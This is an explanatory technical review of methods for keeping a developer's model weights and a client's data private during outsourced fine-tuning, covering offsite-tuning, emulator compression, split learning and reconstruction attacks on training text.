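# Keeping Model Weights Secret When Fine-Tuning Is Outsourced

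## Who has to hide what from whom when fine-tuning is outsourced?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples so that it does a particular job better. It is outsourced when someone other than the holder of the examples owns the model or the machines that do the training. Both sides then have something to lose. The model may have cost its owner many millions of dollars, and the examples may be medical records, contracts or unpublished source code.

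Suppose a hospital wants a language model that drafts discharge letters the way its own doctors write them. It has years of letters to train on, but it is not allowed to upload patient records to an outside company. The model it wants belongs to a developer that will not give anyone a copy. Neither restriction is unreasonable, but together they rule out both sending the letters to the developer and sending the model to the hospital.

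### Weights, gradients and adapters

A large language model is a calculation done in a series of layers, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The first layer combines the input text, converted to numbers, with its own weights and passes the result to the second layer, and so on up to the last, which gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. They change with each input while the weights stay the same, so activations carry traces of the input text.

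To train a model, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and expresses the error as a single number called the loss. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

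Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the original training but starts from finished weights. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) defines the task as finding the change Δ to the weights Θ that minimizes the loss L(Θ + Δ, D) on the new data D. The tuned model then has the weights Θ + Δ. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual dataset at a few hundred to several thousand examples, much smaller than the text used for the original training and typically more sensitive.

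Changing every weight takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what has become the leading shortcut, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is far smaller than d or k. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, d is 12,288. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together hold 98,304. LoRA cut the file that stores the result of fine-tuning GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning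 datasets. It fell behind when the dataset contained more than B and A could store, and in some tests also when each training step used a large batch of examples.

A 35-megabyte file with none of the original weights in it doesn't solve the hospital's problem, because every forward and backward pass during training still uses the frozen W₀. Whoever runs the training therefore needs all 350 gigabytes. Xiao and colleagues likewise object that methods that train only a few parameters save memory but still assume access to the entire model.

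A developer has commercial and safety reasons to keep its weights secret. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to a figure cited in *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025), while copying the finished weights costs next to nothing. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, since they condense the data, algorithms and computing power that went into them. A leak is also a safety risk, because someone who runs a private copy escapes the owner's monitoring and can fine-tune away the refusals that the owner trained in.

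Weights are a discrete digital object, which helps the defender because an owner can keep them on a few well-guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by contrasting weights with know-how, which sits in people's heads and chat logs, though it adds that access to weights can also give away some of that know-how. An owner who sends weights to customers loses the advantage of keeping them in a few guarded places.

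### Three roles and four arrangements

Outsourced fine-tuning involves three roles. The model owner holds the trained weights and wants to keep them secret. The data owner holds the fine-tuning data and wants to keep it private. The host runs the machines that do the fine-tuning. The host may be one of the two owners or a third party, and most of the differences between arrangements depend on which it is.

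| Arrangement | Host | What the model owner sees | What the data owner sees | What an outside host sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's fine-tuning service | Model owner | The data and the tuned model | Only the tuned model's answers | Nothing, unless the model owner rents its machines |
| The data owner's own machines | Data owner | Nothing of the data | All the weights | Nothing |
| A third-party cloud | Cloud company | Nothing of the data, if the cloud keeps the parties apart | Only the tuned model's answers, on the same condition | Weights and data, unless something shields them |
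| Work divided between the parties | Both | Activations and gradients, or trained layers that come back | Some original layers, sometimes with a weaker stand-in for the rest | Nothing, unless either party rents its machines |

Commercial fine-tuning of closed models has mostly followed the first row. The customer uploads examples, the model owner trains, and the customer can use the tuned model but never holds it. According to Google Cloud's documentation for its Gemini models, the tuned model and a transformed copy of the dataset stay in a region the customer chooses, but the computation may move to other regions in the US or the EU without the customer noticing. That could rule out the service for a hospital with rules about where records may go.

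The service is also getting harder to buy. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers cannot start new jobs either. Google still offers fine-tuning, and its guide *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows developers how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash with training data placed in Google's cloud storage. Providers that sell fine-tuning usually offer it for only some of their models. According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), a paper on private fine-tuning, organisations with sensitive data often tune an open model on their own machines instead and accept lower quality. The paper treats this as the normal setting for its own method.

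Running the developer's closed model on the hospital's machines would keep the records at the hospital, but it would also give the hospital the weights the developer wants to protect. *PrivTune* (2025) makes this objection to earlier privacy methods that assume the cloud model's full weights can be stored on the user's device. Hardware is a second obstacle, since GPT-3 needs 350 gigabytes of graphics memory just to answer questions and more for training.

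A neutral cloud company can read the memory of its own machines, so without special protection it can read both the model owner's weights and the customer's data. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) lists who might take advantage: a rogue administrator or another tenant who copies weights or prompts, a saboteur who alters the weights, and the cloud company itself, which might break its contract by training other models on the customer's data. Its examples of customers are banks, insurers and healthcare providers, for which a promise from the cloud company is often not enough. These customers may also have weights to protect. For example, a hospital that tunes a public model on its records ends up owning a model that may contain patient data.

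The remaining option is to divide the work so that neither party hands over everything. In offsite-tuning, the model owner sends the data owner a few original layers and a weakened substitute for the rest, and the data owner trains the original layers on its own machines. In split learning, each party runs some of the layers, and the two exchange activations and gradients throughout training. A third-party cloud can divide the work internally by running the sensitive part in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor closed to the machine's operator. All three methods still leave some information exposed, and how much that information reveals has to be tested.

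The word "server" can mislead in this literature. Most papers on divided fine-tuning call the model owner "the server" and the data owner "the client", as *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) does explicitly. This makes sense when the owner runs its own machines. But if the owner rents a cloud, the actual server belongs to a third company, and a method that protects "the server's model" from the client may do nothing to protect it from that company. In federated learning, "the server" means the party that collects and combines everyone's updates.

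### Curious and malicious parties

A claim that a method keeps something secret means little without an assumption about what the other side is willing to do. Cryptographers commonly use two such assumptions. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives; *FastSecAgg* (2020) gives essentially this definition. A malicious party may break the protocol. *VFEFL* (2025) assumes an honest-but-curious server and partly malicious clients. A malicious client can submit made-up model parameters to spoil the joint result, or collude with others to learn an honest client's secrets.

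In the running case, the developer might face an honest-but-curious hospital, which trains on real discharge letters, returns what it agreed to return, and studies whatever it receives. A malicious hospital could also choose its inputs to learn about the hidden layers, so a defence that works against an honest-but-curious hospital may not stop a malicious one.

Many papers assume that the other party does its task correctly but looks for extra information. Frikha and colleagues assume this of the cloud provider, so their guarantee doesn't cover a cloud that tampers. Chrapek and colleagues worry about this kind of tampering, since a cloud company might quietly compress a customer's model to save money. They describe such a company as "not malicious" because it means no harm, but it is malicious by the cryptographers' definition because it departs from what the parties agreed.

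Shi and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious model provider and test its attempts to reconstruct the client's text. They don't say what kind of adversary the client might be, and they don't test any attacks on the weights, which is a serious gap for anyone who mainly cares about the weights.

### Five things to measure

The same paper does offer a useful checklist. Its five measures are:

1. Utility: how well the tuned model does its task. The paper uses accuracy on question-answering benchmarks.
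2. Privacy of the client's data during training. The paper runs reconstruction attacks and scores the overlap between recovered and original text, where 100 means a perfect match.
3. Privacy of the client's data during use, scored the same way, once the tuned model is answering questions.
4. Privacy of the server's model, for which the paper counts the layers that the client receives.
5. Communication cost: how much data the parties exchange during fine-tuning.

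Training and use need separate entries because a method can give protection during one but not the other. In offsite-tuning, the hospital's old letters stay at the hospital during training. Afterwards the tuned layers go back to the developer, which runs the complete model, so every new patient's text goes to the developer too. Shi and colleagues therefore give offsite-tuning the worst possible score for leakage in use, 100.

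The amount of data the parties exchange depends on the tuning method and, in split learning, on the dataset. Tuning OPT-1.3B, a small open model with 24 layers, by split learning required them to exchange 15.2 gigabytes for one dataset and 326.1 for another. Offsite-tuning required 3.5 gigabytes for either dataset, because the parties send only layers and the amount of text makes no difference.

The measure of model privacy is the weakest of the five because a layer count cannot show how closely a determined client could imitate or rebuild the withheld layers. In the split-learning test, the client received 4 of the 24 layers. One of the paper's own designs gives the client the same 4 layers plus a stand-in built from 8 of the 20 withheld layers, for a total of half the original stack. The paper acknowledges that this may be riskier and leaves measuring the risk to future work. The list also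 has no entry for a third-party host, or for computing time and memory, both of which Frikha and colleagues include among their requirements.

### Why federated learning does not help the model owner

Federated learning is probably the form of private machine learning that readers know best. Many participants train one model together without moving their data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced its standard form, federated averaging. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the participants, and each participant trains it on local data and sends the result back. The server then averages the returned models, giving more weight to participants with more data.

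If the developer and the hospital used federated learning, the hospital would have the weights, because every participant must hold the whole model to train it. The standard survey of the field, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), therefore assumes that a malicious participant can inspect every version of the model it receives. In *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), a study of tissue images, the server sends the full current model to all six participants at the start of each round.

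This suits a group of hospitals that build a model together and don't need to hide it from one another, but not a developer with a proprietary model. *FuSeFL* (2025) calls the privacy of the model itself an often underappreciated concern in the field. One remedy it discusses is watermarking, which hides a recognisable pattern in the model. A watermark can help an owner prove misuse later, but it does not stop a participant from keeping a copy.

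The data owner is not fully safe either. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, a server that inspects a participant's update can extract complete training examples from it, so practitioners often add encryption or noise.

Combining federated learning with LoRA shrinks the messages, since participants need to exchange only the thin matrices. But each participant must still have the frozen model on their machine before the first round. Frikha and colleagues reject the closest earlier work to their own because it placed all or part of the proprietary model with the client, although it used protected hardware to guard the LoRA matrices.

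## How can a client tune a model it never receives in full?

Xiao and colleagues designed offsite-tuning for cases like the hospital's, and they name tuning a model on patient records as one of its uses. The method works because training a few layers doesn't require an exact copy of the others. The hospital needs the layers it will train and, between them, a substitute that behaves enough like the rest of the model for the gradients to point in roughly the right direction.

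The procedure has six steps:

1. The model owner divides the layers into three consecutive groups, A₁, E and A₂. A₁ and A₂ are the released layers, usually the first two and the last two. E is the backbone, which contains everything in between.
2. The model owner compresses E into a smaller, weaker stand-in, the emulator E*.
3. The model owner sends A₁, E* and A₂ to the data owner.
4. The data owner joins them into a working model and trains A₁ and A₂ on its private data. The emulator stays frozen and only passes activations forwards and gradients backwards.
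5. The data owner sends back the trained layers, A₁′ and A₂′.
6. The model owner puts them around the original backbone. The result, A₁′–E–A₂′, is the plug-in model.

The last step is somewhat risky, because A₁′ and A₂′ have never run with the real backbone. The data owner can't check the outcome beforehand, since it can only test its layers with the emulator. To match this limit in their experiments, Xiao and colleagues tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) and reported the run with the best emulator score.

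The model owner releases layers at both ends because, for the same number of trainable layers, tuning some at each end clearly beat tuning only the first or only the last ones. Releasing more layers did little to close the remaining gap with full fine-tuning.

Offsite-tuning also reduces the GPU memory the data owner needs. Fine-tuning all of OPT-1.3B took about 30 gigabytes, while offsite-tuning took about 9, or 6 when the data owner trained LoRA matrices inside the released layers.

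### Building the emulator

The emulator must resemble the backbone closely enough to produce useful gradients, but not so closely that the data owner has no reason to come back for the original. Xiao and colleagues tried making emulators by deleting individual weights, storing the weights at lower precision, and dropping whole layers. Only dropping layers left a clear difference in quality between the tuned emulator and the plug-in model.

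The emulator consists of evenly spaced layers from the middle of the model. To keep k of m middle layers, the model owner calculates a stride s = (m − 1)/(k − 1) and keeps the layers at positions 0, s, 2s and so on, rounded down. In the test on OPT-1.3B, the model owner released 4 of the 24 layers and used 8 of the 20 in the middle for the emulator. The stride was 19/7, or about 2.71, so the emulator contained the layers at positions 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16 and 19. The data owner therefore held 12 layers instead of 24.

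In this plain version all 12 are exact copies. The compression consists of leaving layers out, and nothing disguises the ones that stay in.

A model owner with computing power to spare can go further and distil the emulator, which means training it to imitate the backbone. The loss is the average squared distance between their outputs:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖E*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ denotes the activations A₁ produces for the i-th of N texts. Xiao and colleagues distilled on one thirtieth of the Pile, a large public text collection. The eight layers start as copies of the originals, but distillation changes them, so the data owner holds no exact weights from the backbone.

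Distillation improves the plug-in model, but it improves the emulator more. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, distillation lowered the OPT-1.3B plug-in model's perplexity (lower means the model predicts the text better) from 14.63 to 13.15 and the tuned emulator's from 18.44 to 15.54. The gap between the two narrowed from 3.81 to 2.39. For GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, it narrowed from 10.79 to 2.70.

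### Three conditions and the first results

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success:

- The plug-in model must beat the untuned original, or the tuning was pointless.
- The plug-in model must beat the tuned emulator, or the data owner would simply keep the emulator.
- The plug-in model must come close to a fully fine-tuned model, or the data owner pays too much for privacy.

The table gives percentage scores for OPT-1.3B with a distilled emulator. The average covers eight question-answering benchmarks, five of which are shown here.

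| Benchmark | Untuned original | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.4 | 24.8 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 41.5 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| WebQuestions | 4.6 | 24.3 | 26.2 | 31.2 |
| RACE | 34.2 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 37.0 |
| SciQ | 84.4 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Average of eight | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |

On average, all three conditions hold. OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, shows the pattern the method aims for. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Compared with that baseline, the tuned emulator is useless on this test, while the plug-in model has learned something.

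On SciQ, by contrast, the emulator is only 0.7 points behind. SciQ's questions come with a short passage that often contains the answer, so a weaker model can probably do well by finding the right phrase.

These results are from early 2023, on a model that was small even then. For two larger models, OPT-6.7B and BLOOM-7.1B, the researchers lacked the hardware for distillation or full fine-tuning, so they did not test the third condition. They also note that an emulator made from about a third of the middle layers would still be huge for a model like GPT-3. A third of GPT-3's 350 gigabytes is more than 110 gigabytes, and few hospitals could train with an emulator that large.

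### A score gap is not secrecy

The claim that offsite-tuning protects the model depends almost entirely on the second condition. Xiao and colleagues interpret the performance gap between the emulator and the plug-in model as a sign that the method "effectively preserves the privacy of the original proprietary model". They argue that the developer's ownership is safe if the hospital can't match the plug-in model's performance with what it holds.

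A large gap gives the hospital a reason to return the trained layers and pay for the full model, but it is a poor measure of how much of the model the developer has given away, or of how much someone could work out from that part. With OPT-6.7B, for example, the data owner held exact copies of 22 of the 32 layers, made up of 18 middle layers kept in the emulator and the 4 released layers. The gap was still wide, at 74.7% against 91.9% on SciQ and 23.4% against 33.8% on OpenBookQA, so by that measure OPT-6.7B was one of the best-protected models in the paper.

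The gap also depends on the test. For the same distilled OPT-1.3B emulator, it was 6.3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and 0.3 points on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. For image models the gap almost vanished. With the image model EVA, the emulator scored 99.52% and the plug-in model 99.63% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Xiao and colleagues reasonably attribute this to easy datasets, but a customer's task may be easy too.

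The tuned emulator scored 46.6 on average, compared with 42.5 for the untuned original. A hospital that left with its tuned emulator would therefore have a model that was better at its own narrow task than the one the developer started with, though about two points worse than the one it could have had by staying.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully shown that their method leaks no information about the model or the data. They leave to future work the question of whether someone could reconstruct either one from the emulator and the released layers. *PrivTune* makes the more specific claim that an emulator's structural similarity to the original model puts the owner's rights at risk, but offers no experiment to support it. Benchmark scores can't show whether a data owner could rebuild the missing layers, which is a question of model extraction.

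### Choosing what to leave out

Later work has mostly used the gap as the measure of model privacy and tried to widen it without hurting the plug-in model. Choosing evenly spaced layers is crude, since some layers matter far more than others.

*CRaSh* (2023) groups neighbouring layers that do similar work, keeps the central layer of each group, and removes the rest. It then fills the empty positions by repeating the layers it kept. This restores the emulator's depth without adding more of the original weights, and the model owner doesn't have to train anything.

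Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, measured the importance of each layer by experiment. They gave every layer a small substitute network, which they call a harmonizer, and an importance score. Then they repeated a cycle:

- Swap about half the layers for their harmonizers, choosing at random but favouring layers with low scores for removal.
- Train the harmonizers in the resulting mixture on public text.
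- Draw several more mixtures and calculate each one's loss L on held-out text.
- Give mixture j the reward rⱼ = exp(−Lⱼ) − (the average of exp(−L) over all the mixtures drawn).
- Adjust the score of every original layer in the mixture by an amount proportional to the reward.

A layer that often appears in better-than-average mixtures ends up with a high score. This scoring is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices from rewards. The data owner then trains the highest-scoring layer from each quarter of the model, instead of just the first and last layers. Harmonizers replace the least important layers.

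ScaleOT gives the model owner two settings. The first, α, is the share of layers that harmonizers replace. Raising it weakens both the emulator and the plug-in model. Each original layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The second setting, β, controls how much the owner simplifies the attention matrices in the original layers that remain in the emulator. The owner does this by breaking each matrix into a sum of simple patterns and discarding the weaker ones. Simplifying attention mostly hurt the emulator, which is what the owner wants, whereas simplifying the feed-forward part badly damaged both models. The default settings are α = 0.25 and β = 0.8.

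The attention step is essential. Without it, ScaleOT's emulator for GPT2-XL was so good that the gap was only 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 for ordinary offsite-tuning. Adding the step raised the gap to 4.3 points and lowered the plug-in model's score by 0.8 points.

The follow-up by the same group, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, starts from a formula instead of trial and error. Compression changes a weight matrix by some amount δ, and GradOT gives each possible change a score:

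score(δ) = ‖Hδ‖₁ − λ (g · δ)

In this formula, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. The first term estimates how much the compression would disturb the gradients, which should be small so that the released layers train almost as they would in the full model. The second term estimates how much the compression would raise the loss, which should be large so that the emulator performs badly. The model owner picks the compression with the lowest score, choosing which patterns to keep in attention and which internal channels to keep in the feed-forward part. Calculating H exactly is infeasible for a large model, so GradOT approximates it from each layer's inputs and gradients.

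GradOT's comparison on OPT-1.3B covers the same eight benchmarks as before. The untuned model averages 42.5 and full fine-tuning 49.9.

| Method | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Gap | Time to build the emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning, layers dropped only | 43.2 | 46.5 | 3.3 | not given |
| Offsite-tuning, distilled | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 | 60 hours |
| CRaSh | 43.6 | 48.4 | 4.8 | not given |
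| ScaleOT | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 | 5 hours |
| GradOT | 45.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 | 10 minutes |

The third condition looks almost met, because ScaleOT matches full fine-tuning and GradOT falls 0.1 points short. GradOT is also much faster. For Meta's LLaMA-7B, ScaleOT took 57 hours and GradOT less than two, which is fast enough that a developer could build a different emulator for each customer. The developer might want to, because GradOT estimates its gradients from sample data, and it worked markedly better with 1,500 questions from public question-answering sets than with general text. The developer therefore gets the best results if it knows roughly what kind of task the customer has.

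GradOT's privacy setting is λ, with separate values for attention and for the feed-forward part. On OpenBookQA, raising the attention value from zero to the highest one tested widened the gap from 2.4 to 4.2 points and lowered the plug-in model's score by 1.4 points. The feed-forward value gave a worse trade-off. Raising it from zero to the default widened the gap by only 0.4 points and lowered the score by 2.2, while a value ten times the default shrank the gap to 1.8 points and reduced the score to 26.4%. The OpenBookQA test has 500 questions, so 0.4 points is two questions, and such small differences are weak evidence for choosing one setting over another.

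Neither method reduces how much of the original model the data owner receives. With ScaleOT's default settings on OPT-1.3B, harmonizers replace 6 of the 24 layers. The data owner gets the other 18, 4 of them intact and 14 with simplified attention but complete feed-forward parts, which hold most of a layer's weights. GradOT's emulator for the same model keeps about 60% of the backbone's parameters. Shi and colleagues measured model privacy by counting the layers the data owner receives. By that measure, ScaleOT is worse than the original method, which hands over 12 layers, but it is better when privacy is measured by the gap.

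A stronger emulator is also more useful to a client who keeps it. On LLaMA-13B, GradOT's tuned emulator answered 37.9% of WebQuestions correctly, compared with 35.4% for the complete plug-in model from offsite-tuning without distillation.

### Many clients and a less flattering retest

Several hospitals might want to tune the same closed model together. *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two systems for this case, FedOT and FATE-LLM, which combine offsite-tuning with federated learning. Each participant trains the released layers with the emulator, and a server merges the results. In a third system, FedBiOT, the server also keeps distilling the emulator on public data between rounds, to limit the harm when the public data differs from the participants' data. Unlike ordinary federated learning, these systems don't give every participant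 the full model.

*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) retested offsite-tuning on LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models from 2023, and got much worse results than the earlier papers. With an emulator compressed by half, offsite-tuning barely improved LLaMA2-7B. The model's average on four question-answering sets rose from 46.0% to 47.0%, while central fine-tuning, with all the data in one place, reached 65.9%. On four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, its average rose from 54.9% to 55.4%, compared with 88.6% for central fine-tuning. Mistral-7B improved slightly more, from 72.9% to 75.2% on GLUE, but central fine-tuning reached 90.7%.

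Fan and colleagues compared offsite-tuning with their own replacement for it, but the comparison was uneven. Their federated version of offsite-tuning trained about 9.5 million parameters, in 4 of the model's 32 layers, while central fine-tuning trained about 76 million. In GradOT's earlier tests on the first LLaMA-7B, even offsite-tuning without distillation raised the average score from 49.8 to 54.1. Still, a developer can't assume that the near-perfect scores on OPT-1.3B will carry over to another model and another task.

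FedProxy drops the distinction between emulator and released layers. The model owner measures how much each layer changes the activations, removes the layers that change them least, and sends clients the rest as one small model. Clients train LoRA matrices throughout that model. The owner then replaces the corresponding layers of the full model with the trained ones. With half of LLaMA2-7B removed to make the small model, the updated full model scored 59.4% on question answering and 80.4% on GLUE.

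The drawback is that clients receive the most influential half of the original layers, about 3.5 billion parameters, and may train all of it. Fan and colleagues say that by protecting intellectual property they mean reducing direct exposure, with no formal guarantee. As evidence, they report that the small model scores 37.3% overall before tuning, against 50.5% for the untuned original. After tuning it scores 64.3%. On GLUE the tuned small model reaches 86.0% on its own, while the full model with the trained layers put back reaches 80.4%. With Mistral-7B the small model also beat the full one, by about one point. FedProxy therefore fails the second of Xiao and colleagues' conditions on these tasks, because a client that wanted a classifier would do better to keep the small model than to use the owner's full one. On question answering the full model stayed well ahead.

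This is the closest these papers come to testing what an emulator reveals, and it measures only the emulator's usefulness. ScaleOT and GradOT also judge model privacy by benchmark scores.

### Keeping the trained part with the client

*PEMA* (Kim, Kim and Bak, 2023) gives the data owner only the model's output layer, without an emulator. This layer turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token. The data owner sends prompts to the model owner and gets back the final activations for each position. It stores these with the target tokens and trains a small add-on, built like a pair of LoRA matrices, to predict those tokens from the activations.

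The add-on never goes to the model owner. When the data owner wants to generate text, it sends a prompt, receives the activations and the model's own probabilities for the next token, and mixes those with the add-on's:

P = λ P_add-on + (1 − λ) P_model

The share λ starts high and falls as the sentence goes on, so that the add-on sets the style and the large model keeps the text coherent. Training with a 1.3-billion-parameter model used 478 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with roughly 5,000 for LoRA. On English-to-German translation, the combined model scored 12.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The untuned model scored 9.6 and offsite-tuning scored 7.7.

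The developer discloses much less this way than by sharing half the layers, though Kim and colleagues list the shared output layer as a risk to model privacy and note that commercial providers don't release theirs. The hospital discloses more, because even during training it would have to send the doctors' notes to the developer as prompts and could withhold only the finished letters.

### What goes back to the model owner

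The data owner keeps the training data but returns the trained layers to the developer. The developer has the original A₁ and A₂ and can compare them with the returned versions, much as a server in federated learning can search a participant's update for training examples. Xiao and colleagues say it is an open question whether the data can be reconstructed from the returned layers, so a hospital should treat those layers as sensitive.

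The data owner also keeps a copy of the trained layers. *VeilTune* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning where the provider wants to keep the trained part secret, lists offsite-tuning among the methods that expose it to the data owner by design. A developer that hoped to sell the tuned model to other hospitals would share its trained layers with the hospital that supplied the data.

The larger exposure comes after training, when every new patient's notes go to the developer. Xiao and colleagues place this outside their scope and refer readers to other methods, such as computing on encrypted data. They argue that labelled training sets are the more valuable asset. That may be true for a business, but a hospital has the same duty to new patients as to past ones. To meet it, the parties would have to change who runs which layers after training. The offline design in GuardedTuning, a set of proposals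 by Shi and colleagues, does this by combining an emulator with split learning.

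## How does dividing the layers between client and server work, and what does the server learn?

In split learning, the data owner, or client, still receives a few released layers, but trains them with the real backbone instead of an emulator. The backbone stays on the model owner's server and is used over the network. Training with the real backbone makes the gradients exact and lets the hospital check the tuned model's answers during training. With OPT-1.3B, Shi and colleagues got 31.4% on OpenBookQA from split learning and 29.1% from offsite-tuning. The drawback is that the developer's server now handles data derived from every letter the hospital trains on.

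### One training step

The simplest form cuts the model in two. The hospital holds the first few layers and the developer holds the rest. A training step goes as follows:

1. The hospital runs a batch of letters through its layers and sends the resulting activations to the developer, along with the labels (the correct answers for the model's predictions).
2. The developer runs the remaining layers, calculates the loss from the labels and works backwards to the cut.
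3. The developer sends back the gradient at the cut, which shows how the loss would respond to small changes in the activations.
4. The hospital works backwards through its own layers and updates them.

Sending the labels to the server can make sense for a model that sorts X-rays, because the label is a single word and the picture stays at the hospital. With a language model, the labels are the input text itself, shifted by one token. If a letter contains "The patient went home on Monday", the model reads "The patient went home on" and the labels are "patient went home on Monday". A hospital that sends the labels is therefore sending the text of the letter. For this reason, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider it essential to calculate the loss on the client's side.

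The three-part form does this by giving the hospital the last few layers as well as the first few. It is also called U-shaped, because the calculation starts at the client, passes through the server and returns. Each step now has four crossings:

1. The hospital runs the first layers and sends their activations to the developer.
2. The developer runs the backbone and sends its activations back.
3. The hospital runs the last layers, calculates the loss from its own labels, works backwards through those layers and sends the gradient to the developer.
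4. The developer passes the gradient backwards through the backbone and returns the gradient at the first cut, which the hospital uses to update its first layers.

*From Prompts to Responses* (2026) calls this layout head-body-tail and describes its aim as protecting both the private input and output. The developer can update the backbone during training or leave it frozen. Updating it takes more computation and tends to give a better model, but the developer then keeps a backbone trained on the hospital's letters.

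Several hospitals can share one server. In the oldest arrangement that Liu and colleagues describe, the hospitals take turns training, and each passes its trained layers to the next. In split federated learning, the hospitals train at the same time, and a server periodically averages their layers.

### How much data crosses the network

Each crossing carries one number per token for every unit of the model's width, known as the hidden size. For a sequence of 512 tokens, a hidden size of 2,048 (that of OPT-1.3B) and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the size is

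512 × 2,048 × 2 = 2,097,152 bytes, or about 2.1 megabytes.

A gradient has the same shape as its activations, so the four crossings of the U-shaped form total about 8.4 megabytes per letter. The two-part form needs half that, plus a few kilobytes for the labels. If the hospital has 10,000 letters of this length, one pass through them in the U-shaped form moves about 84 gigabytes, and training usually takes more than one pass.

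These figures depend on the backbone's hidden size, not on its number of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has a hidden size of 8,192, so the same sequence would need about 34 megabytes.

Once the tuned model is in use, delay matters more than the amount of data sent. Each new token requires a round trip to the server, which carries only 4 kilobytes in each direction at a hidden size of 2,048. But a 500-token letter needs about 500 round trips, and each has to finish before the next can start.

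### The weights stay and the text leaks

Dividing the layers is better for the developer than offsite-tuning, because the client gets no approximate copy of the backbone. This doesn't settle whether a client could copy the backbone using the values it exchanges with the server.

The hospital is worse off, at least during training, because the developer receives activations for every letter on every pass through the data. The developer is also unusually well placed to interpret them, because it built the released layers and knows their starting weights. Anyone who can run those layers can check whether a guessed text would have produced the activations the developer received.

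*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) cites a proof that two different texts almost never produce identical activations in a language model. In principle, the activations therefore identify the text, so privacy depends on how hard it is to recover the text from them. Published attacks suggest that this is often not very hard.

### How much text can the server recover?

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) considered a server that followed the protocol, had no sample data, and knew the architecture of the client's layers but none of the weights. The server still recovered approximations of the training images while building a working imitation of the client's part of the model. When the client held one layer, the imitation classified 97.45% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98% for the original. On small pictures of clothing, the figures were 86.11% and 88%. When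 the client kept only the output layer and the labels, the server inferred every label.

These were small image networks, and guessing one of a few labels is much easier than guessing one of 100,000 tokens. Still, a data owner should not assume that split learning will keep its trained layers private.

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, studied language models and gave the server roughly what a real developer would have. It knows the pre-trained weights of every layer, including the released ones, but not the changes the client makes to them. It also sees all the activations and gradients and has some text of its own. Their attack, BiSR, depends on two facts about fine-tuning:

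- Fine-tuning changes the weights very little, so the original weights remain a good guide to the client's layers.
- The labels are the shifted input, so a gradient that reveals the labels reveals the text as well.

In the main test on Meta's LLaMA2-chat-7B, the client held the first six layers and the last five. BiSR's reconstructions had ROUGE-L scores between 92.6 and 99.6 on five datasets. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and a perfect match scores 100. The highest score was on news articles, where Qin and colleagues marked names, dates and other sensitive details and measured how well the attack recovered them.

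Qin and colleagues tested whether a client could protect itself by first tuning its layers on something else, so that their weights would differ from those the server knows. They tried up to 24,000 steps of this extra tuning. The score was 93.2 without it and 95.1 with it.

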